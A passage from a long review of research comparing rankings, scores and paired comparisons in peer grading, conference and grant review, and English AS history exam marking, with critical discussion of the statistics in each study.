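The fall from 4.0 to 2.6 reversed pairs is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Caragiannis and colleagues attribute it to preparation. The 2015 students had taken many exams but had never had to rank papers. Before the 2016 exam, the researchers gave students the previous year's data to practise with. They had announced this plan in the conference version, promising to release the questions, answers and sample bundles, so they had the explanation in mind before they saw the results.

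The comparison is between two classes that used slightly different materials. Every group that ranked papers in 2016 had already had access to the old ones, so the effect of preparation cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

The 2016 class had a higher average midterm grade than the 2015 class (5.5 compared with 5.0), but this difference explains almost none of the improvement in ranking. In the 2015 data, a midterm grade half a point higher was associated with only about 0.06 fewer reversed pairs, while the drop from 2015 to 2016 was 1.4. A more motivated class could still have taken more care over the ranking, and the new answers may have been easier to tell apart.

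Even if preparation was the cause, it could have worked in at least two ways. Students may have learned how to rank, for example by checking each question separately before deciding on an order. Or they may have learned what a good answer to this kind of question looks like, which would help them just as much if they were giving marks. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give some students practice ranking unrelated material and others only the model answers.

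### Combining the bundles with Borda scores

An instructor needs one ranking of the whole class, but no student can read more than a few papers. To combine the students' rankings, Caragiannis and colleagues mainly use the Borda count, a method from voting theory. Each paper appears in six bundles, each ranked by a different student. A first place earns six points, a second place five, and so on down to one point for last. A paper that comes first once, second four times and fifth once gets 6 + 4 × 5 + 2 = 28 points out of a possible 36. The instructor then sorts the papers by their totals and breaks ties at random.

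The method works because a paper's rank among five randomly chosen others roughly indicates its rank in the class. Suppose that graders make no mistakes and a paper is better than 80% of the others. On average, it beats four of the five papers in its bundle, which earns it five points per bundle, or 30 in total. A paper that is better than 70% of the class averages 27. But the random choice of papers shifts each total by two or three points, so even without grading mistakes, the better paper comes out ahead only about 82% of the time.

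To see how real mistakes would add to this, Caragiannis and colleagues simulated exams with 10,000 students. For each simulated grader, they picked a Patras student at random and copied that student's errors. For example, if the student had swapped the two best papers, the simulated grader swapped the two best papers in a new bundle. They ran 1,000 simulated exams for each year and compared the final rankings with the true order.

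| Pairs counted | Perfect graders | Errors as in 2015 | Errors as in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 92.0% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| Pairs with a paper from the top 10% | 97.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Pairs at least 5% of the class apart | 95.5% | 82.4% | 88.3% |

The table gives the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing would produce 50%. The results are impressive given that the bundles contain only 150,000 comparisons, or 0.3% of the roughly 50 million pairs that 10,000 papers form. The ranking is also more reliable for pairs that include a top paper, which matters if the purpose is to award distinctions. For a pass mark in the middle of the class, 80% or 85% is less satisfactory.

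A more elaborate way of combining the rankings would add little. A Borda total doesn't show which places produced it, so Caragiannis and colleagues looked for the best rule that uses all six places a paper received. They proved that no such rule can beat Borda when graders are perfect. When graders make the errors the Patras students made, the best rule recovers 80.1% of pairs for 2015 and 85.7% for 2016, a gain of less than one percentage point over Borda.

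Such rules can also be hard to defend to students. For one type of simulated grader, the best rule ranks a paper with five first places and one last place above a paper with five first places and one second place. This makes statistical sense, because a lone last place is probably a grader's blunder, while a second place may mean that another paper was better. But a student could move up the ranking because a grader put their paper last instead of second, which never happens with Borda.

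In simulations, larger bundles produce more accurate rankings. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014), in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading*, simulated classes of about 1,000 students who graded perfectly and received their bundles at random. Borda recovered the correct order of 73.3% of pairs with bundles of two, 87.5% with four, 92.0% with six, 94.2% with eight and 96.3% with twelve. Going from six to twelve doubles every student's reading and gains about four percentage points. The Patras experiments used only bundles of six, so they don't show whether real students would rank twelve papers as carefully.

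Certainty about the whole order would take far more work, because every pair of papers would have to appear together in at least one bundle. If two papers are neighbours in the true order and no grader sees both, swapping them would not change any ranking, so nobody could tell which is better. With k papers per bundle and k graders per paper, each paper is compared with at most k(k − 1) others, so a class of 1,000 would need bundles of at least 33.

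The simulated percentages are too uncertain to justify their decimals. Copying a student's errors into a new bundle assumes that people are as likely to swap two papers of nearly equal quality as two that are far apart. Real graders probably confuse close papers more often, and those errors affect the final ranking less. Trade-offs between questions would have the opposite effect, since they would make many pairs harder to judge. It is unclear which effect is larger.

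Caragiannis and colleagues also derived a formula that uses the noise matrix to predict their simulation results to within a tenth of a percentage point. They describe this as a validation of their theory, and it does confirm the mathematics, including the simplifying assumption of an infinitely large class. But the formula and the simulations both start from the errors recorded at Patras, so their agreement can't show that a real exam with 10,000 students would reach 80% or 85%.

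### No scores and no ordinary bundles

*Recent Advances in Large-Scale Peer Grading* (Caragiannis, 2017), a later overview, repeated the claim that students find ranking easier than judging quality in absolute terms. The Patras experiments cannot test this claim because the students only ranked papers and never scored them. Students who ordered 83% of pairs correctly by ranking might have ordered 75% or 90% correctly by scoring. The improvement in 2016 is not evidence for ranking either, since practice might have made scoring more accurate by the same amount.

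Some students may have ranked the papers by scoring them instead of comparing them with each other. Each paper had three questions, so a student could easily give each answer a private mark, add up the marks and sort the totals. In these bundles, this gives the correct order whatever weights the student uses, provided the marks reflect the levels of the answers.

Another limitation is that the figures of 74% and 83% apply only to pairs in which one paper is at least as good as the other on every question. They don't show how well students would order papers A and C from the earlier example. A teacher could create a correct order for pairs like A and C by announcing how many points each question is worth, but students would then have to estimate the size of each difference and add them up. That would require the same judgments as scoring, so ranking might lose any advantage it has on simpler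 pairs.

The experiments also do not measure consistency. The published data list each student's ranking and exam grade but not which bundle the student ranked, so readers cannot check whether students who saw the same papers agreed.

The students also had no reason to cheat, because the papers were invented and their own exams were not in the pool. In a real course, a student could deliberately rank strong rivals at the bottom of a bundle. Caragiannis and colleagues leave this problem to future research. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, Dery later proposed combining ratings with paired comparisons, partly to discourage such strategic grading.

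The researchers could easily have added a scoring group by asking half of the class to mark each paper in the same kind of bundle out of ten, then sorting the papers by mark and counting reversed pairs in both groups. With 120 students in each half, and if errors varied as much as in 2015, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one pair in fifteen. Tied marks could have counted as half an error, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues.

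## Scores and rankings from the same reviewers: a project class, a conference and grant panels

The Patras students only ranked, but other graders have given both scores and rankings for the same work: students in a project class, reviewers at a machine-learning conference, and scientists who judge grant applications. The Mechanical Turk experiments randomly assigned people to score or to compare, but these studies did not. They answer more practical questions, such as how much information an organiser loses by keeping only the order in a set of scores, and what a ranking adds once a reviewer has scored everything.

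### A class in which nobody ranked

*Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading* (Raman and Joachims, 2014) used data from a course with about 170 students and nine teaching assistants. Groups of three or four students worked on a project for eight weeks, presented a poster and handed in a report of about ten pages. Each student graded other groups' work on a ten-point scale, where 10 meant "perfect", 5 "borderline" and 1 "unsatisfactory". The 42 posters received 996 student reviews, about 24 each, and the 44 reports received 586, about 13 each.

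The researchers analysed these grades in two ways. First they used the grades as numbers, either averaging them or fitting a statistical model of scores. Then they kept only the order that each student's grades implied. For example, a student who gave three posters 9, 7 and 7 had ranked the first above the other two, with no preference between those two. To combine the orders, the researchers used several models, including the Bradley–Terry model and the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it reverses relative to the true order.

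No student was asked for a ranking, so this design tests the analysis and not the act of judging. Raman and Joachims think real rankings might have been more accurate, since students would not have had to worry about what an 8 means. Real rankings would also have contained more information, because students gave some projects the same grade. If one student's grades varied as much as the grades overall, about a fifth of that student's pairs were ties.

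The researchers compared each result with the final grades from the course staff and measured error as the share of pairs in the wrong order, so a random order would have an error of 50%. Most methods of both kinds had an error between 20% and 30%. For the posters, no method was clearly worse than another. For the reports, the Mallows methods beat the statistical model of scores, but the plain average also did surprisingly well. The researchers found no evidence that the scores helped once the rankings were known.

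The large number of reviews may explain why the two approaches performed so similarly. Among 24 students, lenient and severe graders largely balance out, so an order-based method has little leniency to remove. But when Raman and Joachims repeated the analysis with fewer reviewers, most order-based methods still did about as well as the score-based ones.

The report results are a better test of accuracy than the poster results, because the instructor and the head teaching assistant each graded half of the reports without seeing the students' grades. For the posters, a teaching assistant set the final grade after reading the student reviews, which makes every method look more accurate than it was.

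The teaching assistants disagreed with each other even more than the 20% to 30% error would suggest. To measure this, the researchers ordered the items by one assistant's grades, then ordered them again using a grade for each item drawn from the other assistants. The two orders conflicted on 47.5% of pairs for posters and 34.0% for reports. The students' combined grades matched the assistants' grades much better than the assistants matched each other on posters, and about as well on reports.

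The 47.5% may understate how much the assistants agreed about quality. The second order mixes grades from several people, so a severe assistant's posters drop down the list, as essay B fell behind C when Omar marked one and Ruth the other. Group members also took turns presenting, so two assistants had often seen different presenters. Both figures are imprecise, with standard deviations of 21 and 14 percentage points. The comparison also sets the pooled judgment of 24 students against single grades from assistants.

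The order of the grades was also enough to identify careless graders. Raman and Joachims added ten invented graders whose grades were random numbers with a realistic mean and spread. For the posters, the Mallows methods placed all ten among the 20 least reliable graders. For the reports, where each student had graded about four items instead of seven, the same methods identified 70% to 80% of the invented graders. Most order-based methods did better at this than the model of scores.

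### Conference reviewers who scored first and ranked later

The organisers of NIPS 2016, a leading machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to rank papers as well as score them. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews of 2,425 papers, scoring each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity. The organisers requested the rankings after the reviews were in but before the decisions came out, and 2,189 reviewers ranked all the papers they had reviewed. The rankings played no part in the decisions.

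The scores were too high and too close together. Under the guidelines, only the top 30% of papers deserved a 3 or more, yet nearly 60% of scores were that high. For technical quality, 83% of scores were either 2 or 3. When one reviewer scored two papers on the same feature, the scores were equal more than 30% of the time. Two scores drawn at random from all the conference's scores would match about as often (35% to 37%, depending on the feature), so the ties result from reviewers using so little of the scale. Ties were even more common among the strongest papers, where the committee most needed help.

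A ranking has no ties, so the reviewers who ranked ordered every one of these pairs. Counting these pairs somewhat overstates the benefit of ranking, because a committee can also average the four scores, and the average has 17 possible values, so it produces fewer ties than a single score. A forced order may also be arbitrary if the reviewer thought two papers were equally good.

Reviewers' rankings agreed with the median of their own four feature scores in about 90% of pairs. The disagreements in the remaining pairs are not necessarily mistakes, since the four features may leave out something that matters to the reviewer's overall opinion.

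Different reviewers disagreed about as often in their rankings as in their scores. The comparison used 696 pairs of judgments for rankings and between 513 and 572 for scores, depending on the feature, so it could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. Shah and colleagues also biased the comparison slightly against rankings by dropping tied scores, which removed many close calls that the rankings still included. If reviewers had ordered their tied papers at random, disagreement in the rankings should have been higher. The similar rates weakly suggest that reviewers had real preferences between papers they scored the same. A direct test would check, for tied pairs only, whether a second reviewer preferred the same paper.

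The rankings also mostly agreed with the conference's decisions. When a reviewer had read one accepted and one rejected paper, the reviewer ranked the accepted one higher in roughly five cases out of six. Among the accepted papers and the best rejected ones, reviewers' rankings contradicted the decision in 27% to 28% of cases. The committee had based its decisions partly on the same reviewers' scores, so this agreement is not an independent check of the rankings.

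Comparing reviewers' scores with their rankings revealed some odd reviews. In 55 pairs, a reviewer gave one paper higher scores on all four features and then ranked it below the other. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a "fatal flaw" above a paper without one. Either these reviewers were careless or the form did not let them express what they thought. Shah and colleagues recommend that conferences check for such contradictions automatically and ask the reviewer to explain them. They also recommend collecting scores for separate features and a ranking for the overall judgment.

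### Canadian grant applications

Research funders have also used rankings to decide who gets money. Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, studied 3,156 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research between 2014 and 2017. In the first phase, reviewers judged the applicant's record. In the second, new reviewers judged the research plans of the best third. Each application usually had five reviewers, and each reviewer handled about 13 applications in the first phase and 10 in the second.

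Reviewers gave each application letter grades on several criteria, and the funder converted the grades to a total score. Sorting the totals produced a first ranking, which reviewers then adjusted as they saw fit, breaking any ties. The funder converted each position to a percentile and averaged the percentiles.

The study measures consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single reviewers' judgments that comes from differences between the applications.

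| Phase | Scores | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the applicant | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 2: the research plan | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The gain in the second phase is large. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five reviewers would have a reliability of 0.63 with scores and 0.75 with rankings. It would take about nine reviewers who score to match five who rank.

Tamblyn and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to tie-breaking. In the first phase, 84% of reviewers had at least one tie to break, and ties affected nearly a third of a typical reviewer's applications. Reviewers who have to separate two tied applications may notice finer differences, which would matter most in the second phase, after the weaker applicants had been eliminated.

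But the switch to percentiles could have raised reliability even if no reviewer had reconsidered anything, because it removes differences in leniency. Converting the original scores to percentiles would also remove them, but the study does not report how reliable the converted scores would have been. The table therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from reviewers' second look and how much from the conversion.

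A good application in a strong batch loses out under percentiles, as it does under rescaled marks. This was a real risk here because chairs chose reviewers for their expertise, not at random.

The study also concludes, on thin evidence, that ranking is less prone to bias. Its reason is that women in the first phase got significantly lower scores than men with similar publication records, but not significantly lower ranks. The gap was about 0.15 standard deviations for scores and 0.09 for ranks, but the margin of error for ranks extends to 0.22, which is more than the gap in scores. In the second phase, early-career applicants lost about 0.3 standard deviations under both methods. Higher reliability also does not establish higher accuracy, because, as Tamblyn and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had a direct measure of how good the applications were.

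### A panel that picked its top six

*A new approach to grant review assessments* (Gallo, Pearce and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which reviewers score every proposal but rank only their top choices. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs reviews for funders, tried it in 2020. Ranking all 28 proposals would be tedious, and a funder with money for three has little use for the order of the bottom twenty. A panel of 12 reviewers discussed the proposals and scored them from 1 (best) to 5, with one decimal place. After seeing the panel's average scores, ten of the reviewers each submitted a ranked list of the six proposals they most wanted to fund.

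Scores and rankings from the same person can conflict. Pearce and Erosheva (2022), in *A Unified Statistical Learning Model for Rankings and Scores*, note that these reviewers shared their scores openly during the discussion but ranked the proposals in private after hearing about all of them. Some may have changed their minds in between.

Their model, the Mallows-Binomial, uses both kinds of data without converting one into the other. It gives each proposal a quality p between 0 and 1, where lower is better. A score on the 41-step scale behaves like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Rankings follow the Mallows model:

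probability of a ranking ∝ e^(−θ × d)

d is the Kendall distance between the ranking and the order of the p values, and θ measures how strongly reviewers agree. If θ is 1, each additional reversed pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.37. A computer finds the values of p and θ that make all the scores and rankings together most probable.

An invented example shows how this breaks ties. Sixteen reviewers score three proposals from 0 (best) to 4. Half give 0, 0 and 3, the other half give 1, 1 and 3, and all sixteen rank the first proposal above the second. The first two proposals have the same average score. The model estimates practically the same quality for both but puts the first one ahead, which shows a funder the panel's preference.

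In another example, fourteen of sixteen reviewers rank the first proposal above the second, and their scores for the two balance out. The other two reviewers dislike the first proposal so much that its average falls below the second's. The model restores the majority's order, which Gallo and colleagues present as protection against outliers. This helps if those two reviewers are eccentric, but if only they noticed a serious error, the panel has lost its most useful information.

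On the real panel, the lists only broke two ties and moved one proposal from ninth to twelfth place. The top three stayed the same, and since such a panel usually funds about three proposals, the same projects would probably have been funded.

The lists did make the result look less certain. The best two averages were about 1.46 and 1.50 on the five-point scale. Despite this small gap, Gallo and colleagues estimated a 99.7% probability that the leading proposal was really first when they used only the scores. When they included the lists, the estimate fell to 57.6%. A funder with money for only one project would have reason to look again at the top three.

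However, reviewers could see the average scores while they ranked, so the lists are not fully separate evidence. The case also shows only that the procedure is workable, not whether the proposals that did well under it led to better research.

### Whether only the order in scores is usable

These studies treat scores as worth keeping. A common objection is that graders use scales that differ in unknown ways, so only the order of each person's scores is reliable. One reviewer may score everything too high or too low, while another may leave wide gaps between strong pieces of work and narrow gaps between weak ones. Simple corrections can also do harm. John Langford, a programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, reported that adjusting scores for differences between reviewers generally made things significantly worse.

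Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that scores keep usable information even then. They assume only that each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. The distortion can otherwise take any form, even one chosen by an adversary.

Suppose papers A and B are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one paper each, and B is better. Reviewer 1 would give A a 1 and B a 5, while reviewer 2 would give A a 6 and B an 8. Neither reviewer reads both papers, so there are no rankings, and anyone relying on them has to toss a coin. Choosing the paper with the higher score does no better here. It picks B if reviewer 2 reads B (8 against 1) and A if reviewer 2 reads A (6 against 5), so it is right half the time.

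Wang and Shah instead choose at random, with a preference for the higher score that grows with the gap. In one version, the probability of picking the higher-scoring paper is

(1 + g / (1 + g)) / 2

where g is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a very large gap gives almost 100%.

| Assignment | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of picking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 reads A, reviewer 2 reads B | 1 | 8 | 94% |
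| Reviewer 2 reads A, reviewer 1 reads B | 6 | 5 | 25% |

Both assignments are equally likely, so the rule picks the better paper 59% of the time.

The rule works because a misleading gap is always smaller than the correct gap in the opposite assignment. B leads by 7 in the first row and trails by 1 in the second. The total, 7 − 1 = 6, equals reviewer 1's preference for B (5 − 1 = 4) plus reviewer 2's (8 − 6 = 2). Both reviewers prefer B, so the total is positive whatever scales they use. If B trails in one assignment, it must lead by more in the other, so a rule that is more likely to follow large gaps than small ones is right more than half the time on average. The rule has to be random because Wang and Shah also proved that no fixed rule can guarantee better results than a coin toss for every possible pair of scales.

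The theorem refutes the claim that only the order of a reviewer's scores is usable, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. In one test case, the papers' true values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and one reviewer adds a full point to everything. The formula above then picks the better paper about 55% of the time. Because the formula is built to protect against the worst scales, it succeeds only about 61% of the time even when both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, while simply choosing the higher score would then always be right.

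The proof also assumes that reviewers are assigned at random and that each reviewer's scores put papers in the same order as their ranking. Conferences and funders usually match papers with experts instead of assigning them at random, and at NIPS, scores and rankings conflicted in about one pair in ten. The proof still holds if scores contain random errors, as long as the errors follow the same distribution for every reviewer and paper. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may not match their comparisons at all. For peer review, they suggest using some randomness in decisions near the acceptance line, where a small gap may reflect only who reviewed which paper.

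### Asking for comparisons only when scores tie

When scores are useful but often tied, a simple solution is to collect scores and ask graders to compare the tied items. Dery built this into R2R ("rating to ranking"), a phone-based system for grading class presentations. After each presentation, students choose one of five grades, from "needs improvement" (1) to "outstanding" (5). If a student has already used that grade, the system asks which of the two projects is better.

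Suppose a student gives the first project a 5, the second a 4 and the third a 5. The system has the student compare the first and third, and the student prefers the third. The fourth project also gets a 5. The system has the student compare it with the first project, now the lower of the two earlier fives, and the student prefers the fourth. The student then compares the fourth with the third and prefers the third. The final order is third, fourth, first, second, and the student made only three of the six possible comparisons.

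Students at Ariel University in Israel used the system in ten sessions with 8 to 12 projects each, and Dery analysed the answers of 244 of them. Ties were a problem because 85 of the 97 projects had a median grade of "outstanding" or "very good". Students answered an average of 6.5 to 14.6 comparison questions per session, 62% to 77% fewer than the number of possible pairs.

Comparing R2R with a method that asks about all 45 pairs overstates its savings, because a ranking doesn't require every pair. A student could place each new project by comparing it with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For ten projects, this takes at most 25 questions. Students in the ten-project sessions answered 10.6 to 13.9 on average, so R2R saved roughly half of the comparisons, but students also had to score all ten projects.

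The system combines the students' answers by sorting projects by median grade and breaking ties by Borda count. This method left significantly fewer ties than the plain average and several refined versions of the median, especially with few graders. Otherwise, its order differed from that of the plain averages on only 2.6% of pairs, or about one pair in a session with ten projects.

Dery did not compare the results with an instructor's grades, so there is no evidence that the extra questions made the order more accurate. Students could not say that two projects were equally good, and some of their answers may have been guesses. In R2R, students also never compare projects they scored differently, such as a 5 and a 4, so the method would miss the kind of contradiction that the NIPS organisers found by collecting complete rankings.

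## History essays marked, ranked against examples and compared in pairs

Exam boards in England train and monitor their markers, so ranking can be tested there with professional graders. Holmes and colleagues ran such a test for Ofqual, using three AS history questions from summer 2016, one each from the exam boards AQA, OCR and Pearson. Students usually take AS exams at about 17. Each question asked them to analyse between one and three historical sources, and the maximum marks were 25, 20 and 12.

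Markers disagree a lot about these answers. When two markers' marks were turned into rank orders, the orders correlated at about 0.53 on average, compared with around 0.7 for ordinary essay questions, so ranking had plenty of room to improve agreement.

### Three ways to put 60 answers in order

The researchers randomly selected 60 answers to each question and put them in order by three methods.

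The marks came from a separate project, which Holmes, Morin and colleagues describe in *Marking consistency studies*. For each history paper, six to eight examiners marked 100 scripts using the exam board's mark scheme, about eight months after they had marked that paper in the real exam. They first marked some practice scripts, and the principal examiner discussed problems with them by email or phone. The researchers dropped one of the 22 history markers, whose work the principal examiner had rated "problematic".

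For the rankings, the researchers recruited 12 to 15 examiners per question, including the principal examiner. These examiners used a diagram instead of the mark scheme. It showed the qualities of a good answer, with larger bubbles for more important ones. Each principal examiner also chose six or seven example answers as anchors. Good anchors are easy to judge, consistent in quality throughout, and evenly spaced from weak to excellent. The examiners spent a day learning the diagram and discussing the anchors.

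At home, each examiner put all 60 answers in a single order. The suggested method was to decide which two anchors an answer fell between, then compare it with the answers already in that gap. Six anchors create seven gaps, so each gap ends up with about nine answers on average. The anchors help because examiners already know them well and all start from the same ones. They do not save many comparisons, since an examiner could also place an answer among 60 others in about six comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

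The same examiners also made paired comparisons, half of them before the ranking and half after it. Each saw 60 random pairs on a screen and clicked on the better response. The pool included the anchors as ordinary answers. A Bradley–Terry model combined the results into one rank order per question, based on 892 comparisons each for AQA and OCR and 705 for Pearson.

In all three of these orders, the anchors were in exactly the same sequence as the principal examiners had put them. Holmes and colleagues take this as a sign that the anchors were well chosen, but the evidence is weak because the judges had just spent a day studying the anchors in that sequence.

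### Ranking and marking produced similar agreement

The table shows the average rank correlations between single examiners and the principal examiner, and between all pairs of examiners.

| Question | With principal examiner, marking | With principal examiner, ranking | Among examiners, marking | Among examiners, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| OCR | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
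| Pearson | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Neither method was clearly more consistent. The difference between 0.59 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50). The reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.06, so the true difference could be anything from 0.04 in favour of marking to 0.08 in favour of ranking. A large advantage for ranking is therefore unlikely, at least under these conditions, but a small one is possible.

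All the markers had marked the paper before, but 31 of the 42 rankers had not. Among the rankers, the eight who had marked it (not counting the principal examiners) agreed better with the principal examiner than the new ones did, at 0.66 against 0.58. With so few people this could be chance (p = 0.13), but if the difference is real, inexperience made the ranking results worse. But the rankers also had a full day of in-person training, which should have helped them. The study cannot separate these effects from the effect of the method.

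The teams also differed in size, which explains why correlations between pairs of examiners varied more for ranking (0.15 to 0.86) than for marking (0.33 to 0.73). The fifteen examiners who ranked form 105 pairs and the six who marked form only 15, so the ranking team was more likely to include a pair with an extreme correlation.

Rank correlations also don't measure leniency, which was sometimes large. Across the full OCR history paper, the markers' totals were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11% of the available marks. Anchors might reduce such differences by keeping examiners on a common scale, but the experiment could not test this because every examiner ranked the same 60 answers. No one ranked without anchors, so the anchors' effect on agreement is also unknown.

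Some examiners may have ranked the answers by silently marking them. To check this, Holmes and colleagues compared each group's average ranking with the order from the marks, and found that the experienced examiners' ranking was no closer to it than the new examiners'. But this comparison favours the new examiners, because their averages combine ten or eleven people rather than one to four, and averages of larger groups are more stable. For the Pearson question, the single experienced examiner's ranking correlated at 0.85 with the marks, not far below the 0.91 for ten new examiners combined. Experienced examiners may therefore have relied on the mark scheme, though they had also supplied some of the marks, which would raise the correlation too.

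### The paired method's reliability of almost 0.9

The paired comparisons had a scale separation reliability of 0.87 or 0.88 for every question. This isn't directly comparable with the correlations of 0.52 and 0.53 for single examiners, because it was calculated from the pooled judgments of a whole panel, with each answer appearing in more than 20 comparisons.

The Spearman–Brown formula makes the comparison fairer by estimating the reliability of the marking and ranking panels' averages. For AQA, the average of seven markers whose marks correlate at 0.52 has a reliability of 7 × 0.52 / (1 + 6 × 0.52) = 0.88.

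| Question | Average of all markers | Average of all rankers | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| OCR | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Pearson | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

So pooled marks are about as reliable as the paired comparisons. The rankings are the most reliable because 12 to 15 people each ordered the full set, not because ranking made any one of them more consistent.

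The three methods also produced very similar orders once the judgments were pooled. On average, rankings correlated at 0.90 with both marks and paired comparisons, and paired comparisons correlated at 0.85 with marks. Holmes and colleagues suggest that paired comparisons may capture a slightly different quality from marks, but measurement error alone could explain most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation. Two measures of the same quality can correlate only up to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which is about 0.88 for paired comparisons and marks.

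### Predicting marks on the other history paper

Because the reliability figures were not comparable, Holmes and colleagues measured predictive value instead, by correlating each order with the same students' marks on the other paper of their AS history exam.

| Question | Marking | Ranking | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| OCR | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pearson | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

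No method was best throughout, and the averages were almost identical (0.56 to 0.58). With only 60 students per question, even the gap of 0.08 for AQA could be due to chance.

These figures use all the judgments, and collecting that many would be far too expensive in a real exam. The researchers therefore recalculated the correlations using smaller random samples of the data, drawing 100 samples of each size. They give detailed results for the Pearson question and report very similar patterns for the other two.

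| Examiners | Predictive value, marking | Predictive value, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The second examiner adds more than any later one. It took about 130 paired comparisons, or 4.2 per answer, to match one examiner (0.48), and about 155, or 5.0 per answer, to match two (0.55).

### Working out the time

A paired comparison took 304 seconds on average, which Holmes and colleagues round to five minutes. Since each comparison covers two answers, they count 2½ minutes per answer. The paired method needs 4.2 × 2½ = 10½ minutes per answer to match one examiner and 5.0 × 2½ = 12½ minutes to match two.

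The examiners said ranking 60 answers took them 14.6 hours on average, or about 15 minutes per answer. The researchers had no data on how long marking took and assumed it was about the same.

| Precision | Marking or ranking | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | about 15 minutes | 10½ minutes |
| Two examiners | about 30 minutes | 12½ minutes |

Holmes and colleagues conclude that the methods take roughly the same time to reach the precision of one marker, but that comparing is much quicker for reaching the precision of two. The second result depends on the assumed marking time. If a marker needed only 6¼ minutes per answer, marking each answer twice would take 12½ minutes, the same as five comparisons. The ranking times are also rough, because they come from a survey and ranged from 4 to 40 hours.

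A more serious problem is that the statistical model starts to become unreliable with only about 150 comparisons. The 130 that match one marker are around this limit, and the 155 that match two are barely above it. This is probably partly because the Bradley–Terry model can't give a finite quality value to an answer that wins all its comparisons or loses them all. Even an answer of average quality has a 1 in 8 chance of doing so if it appears in only four comparisons, and the chance is much higher for very good or very bad answers. The steep rise in predictive value between 130 and 155 comparisons may therefore occur partly because the model starts to work properly.

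Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an exam board could not know the breaking point in advance and would have to collect extra comparisons as a safety margin. At ten comparisons per answer, which Kinnear and colleagues generally consider enough, the time rises to 25 minutes per answer, well above the assumed time for one mark and only slightly below the time for two.

The paired method looks better when all the data are used. The full set of Pearson comparisons took 60 hours, while the 12 examiners together spent about 175 hours on ranking. Holmes and colleagues give 15 hours for ranking, but that is the time for one examiner. The paired comparisons therefore reached about the same predictive value (0.66 against 0.65) in about a third of the time. For AQA they were also much quicker but predicted less well, so it is unclear how far this advantage extends. It also matters only to someone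 who wants many judgments of each answer, which exam boards usually cannot afford.

Replacing marks would create other difficulties for an exam board. Holmes and colleagues note that examiners cannot easily explain an answer's rank when it results from many people's choices. They suggest that the existing reviews of marking would become unnecessary because no individual would have decided the result, but students who want to know why they missed a grade may not accept that. The model's quality values are also relative to the other answers in the set, so they cannot be compared directly from year to year.

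### Ranking as training for markers

Ranking could still be useful if it taught examiners to give better marks. OCR, one of the three exam boards, proposed this idea. *Investigating a new method for standardising essay marking using levels-based mark schemes* (Greatorex, Sutch and colleagues, 2019) tested it with ten examiners and AS history exam essays marked out of 50.

In the usual training, examiners practise with a mark scheme that describes several levels of performance. They discuss example essays at a meeting and mark a further sample for the principal examiner to check. In the new version, they first ranked the essays from best to worst, without marks. They then learned what marks the example essays had received and started marking. The new mark scheme had a short description of good work instead of the detailed levels.

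Every examiner went through both kinds of training, using a different essay question for each. One group had the usual training for the first question and the ranking version for the second, and the other group did the reverse. After each training, the examiners marked the same 50 essays.

Examiners marked less accurately after the ranking version of the training. Their marks differed from the principal examiner's by an average of 4.33, compared with 3.78 after the usual training (p = 0.002). They were also more severe, giving on average 2.5 marks fewer than the principal examiner, compared with 1.6 fewer after the usual training. The p-value is probably too low, because the analysis treats about 1,000 marks as independent although they came from only ten people.

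Ranking seems to have reduced examiners' agreement with the principal examiner more than their agreement with each other. The average distance from the group's mean mark was 3.01 after ranking and 2.68 after the usual training. When Greatorex and colleagues adjusted for the different spread of marks under the two mark schemes, this difference almost disappeared (p = 0.63), but the difference in distance from the principal examiner remained significant.

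Nine of the ten examiners said the ranking version took longer. They had to reread essays and find the right place for each new one in a growing pile. Greatorex and colleagues concluded that the procedure was unsuitable for public exams in its current form. They also saw some signs that examiners agreed better after ranking, but only on very good essays for one question and very weak essays for the other.

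The trial shows that ranking a set of examples is not enough to replace a detailed mark scheme. It does not show that ranking itself makes people worse markers, because the ranking version also removed the detailed level descriptions, which may have kept marks close to the principal examiner's. The examiners were also probably more used to the usual training, and the stages of the two versions alternated, so what they learned in one could have affected the other.

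### Rating texts against benchmarks

In benchmark rating, graders score each text by comparing it with a few example texts whose scores are fixed. They are still scoring rather than ranking, but the examples show them what the scores mean.

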